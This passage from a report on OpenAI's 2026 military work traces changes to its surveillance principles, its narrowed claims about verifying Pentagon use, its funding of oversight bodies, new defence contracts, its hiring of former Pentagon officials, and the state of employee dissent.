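On surveillance, the principles are broader than the amended contract in some ways and narrower in others. They protect anyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors, and oppose using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. But they reject only "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, which brings back the main weakness of the original contract, and they don't mention purchased data. The amendment should still bind the Pentagon, but only the principles'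 looser wording may apply to a police force or another security agency that becomes a customer, unless OpenAI negotiates stricter terms.

OpenAI also scaled back its claims about what it could see. In February it had written that its system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, but in July it acknowledged that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings.

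OpenAI has since put more emphasis on government oversight. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published on 18 August 2026, it promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It also plans to test tools that let officials examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions. These reviews could catch misuse that a classifier misses. But only authorised officials would see the findings, so OpenAI's employees would not learn from them whether the military had kept to the agreement.

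The company had also said on 2 March that the Pentagon would convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be "an important forum" for discussing privacy and national security. Neither the July principles nor the August announcement mentions it, and it is unclear whether the group ever met.

### More defence work, and no known second protest

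OpenAI's work for the Pentagon continued to grow, with clearance for classified networks in May and the launch of the military's own ChatGPT in August. In July the company listed eight countries and the European Union's institutions as new partners in cyber defence. NATO was not on that list, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed the NATO contract that Altman mentioned in March.

Outsiders could easily miss other defence contracts. According to Poulson, the government's main public database of such contracts began redirecting visitors to another site in late February, as the administration phased out anonymous access. He found that programmers could still retrieve its data through a software interface.

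On 2 November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth. Driscoll had promoted cheap battlefield drones and commercial software in the Army. OpenAI says he will advise on national security, with a focus on US allies, and help its own teams understand what security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who called the hire "a continuation of their trend" of recruiting senior officials to strengthen government business. The article's earlier examples are Paul Nakasone's appointment to the board and the Anduril partnership, both from 2024. If Lee is right, the 2026 protests did not change the direction OpenAI had already chosen.

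Later that month, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Zier was in charge of the company's limits on military use. Her Pentagon experience should help her predict how officials will interpret a rule, but it may not reassure employees who wanted someone independent of the Pentagon to check those limits.

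There is no public record of a second staff letter against OpenAI's military work between March and early December 2026, or of the company punishing anyone for opposing the agreement. No reporting has linked Jasmine Wang's dismissal in the autumn to her criticism in March.

Lovely reports that employees did win a dispute about the company's politics, forcing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to back down. Lovely also reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a post on AI policy before the company published it. In February, employees had seen the Pentagon contract's wording only after OpenAI signed it, if at all.
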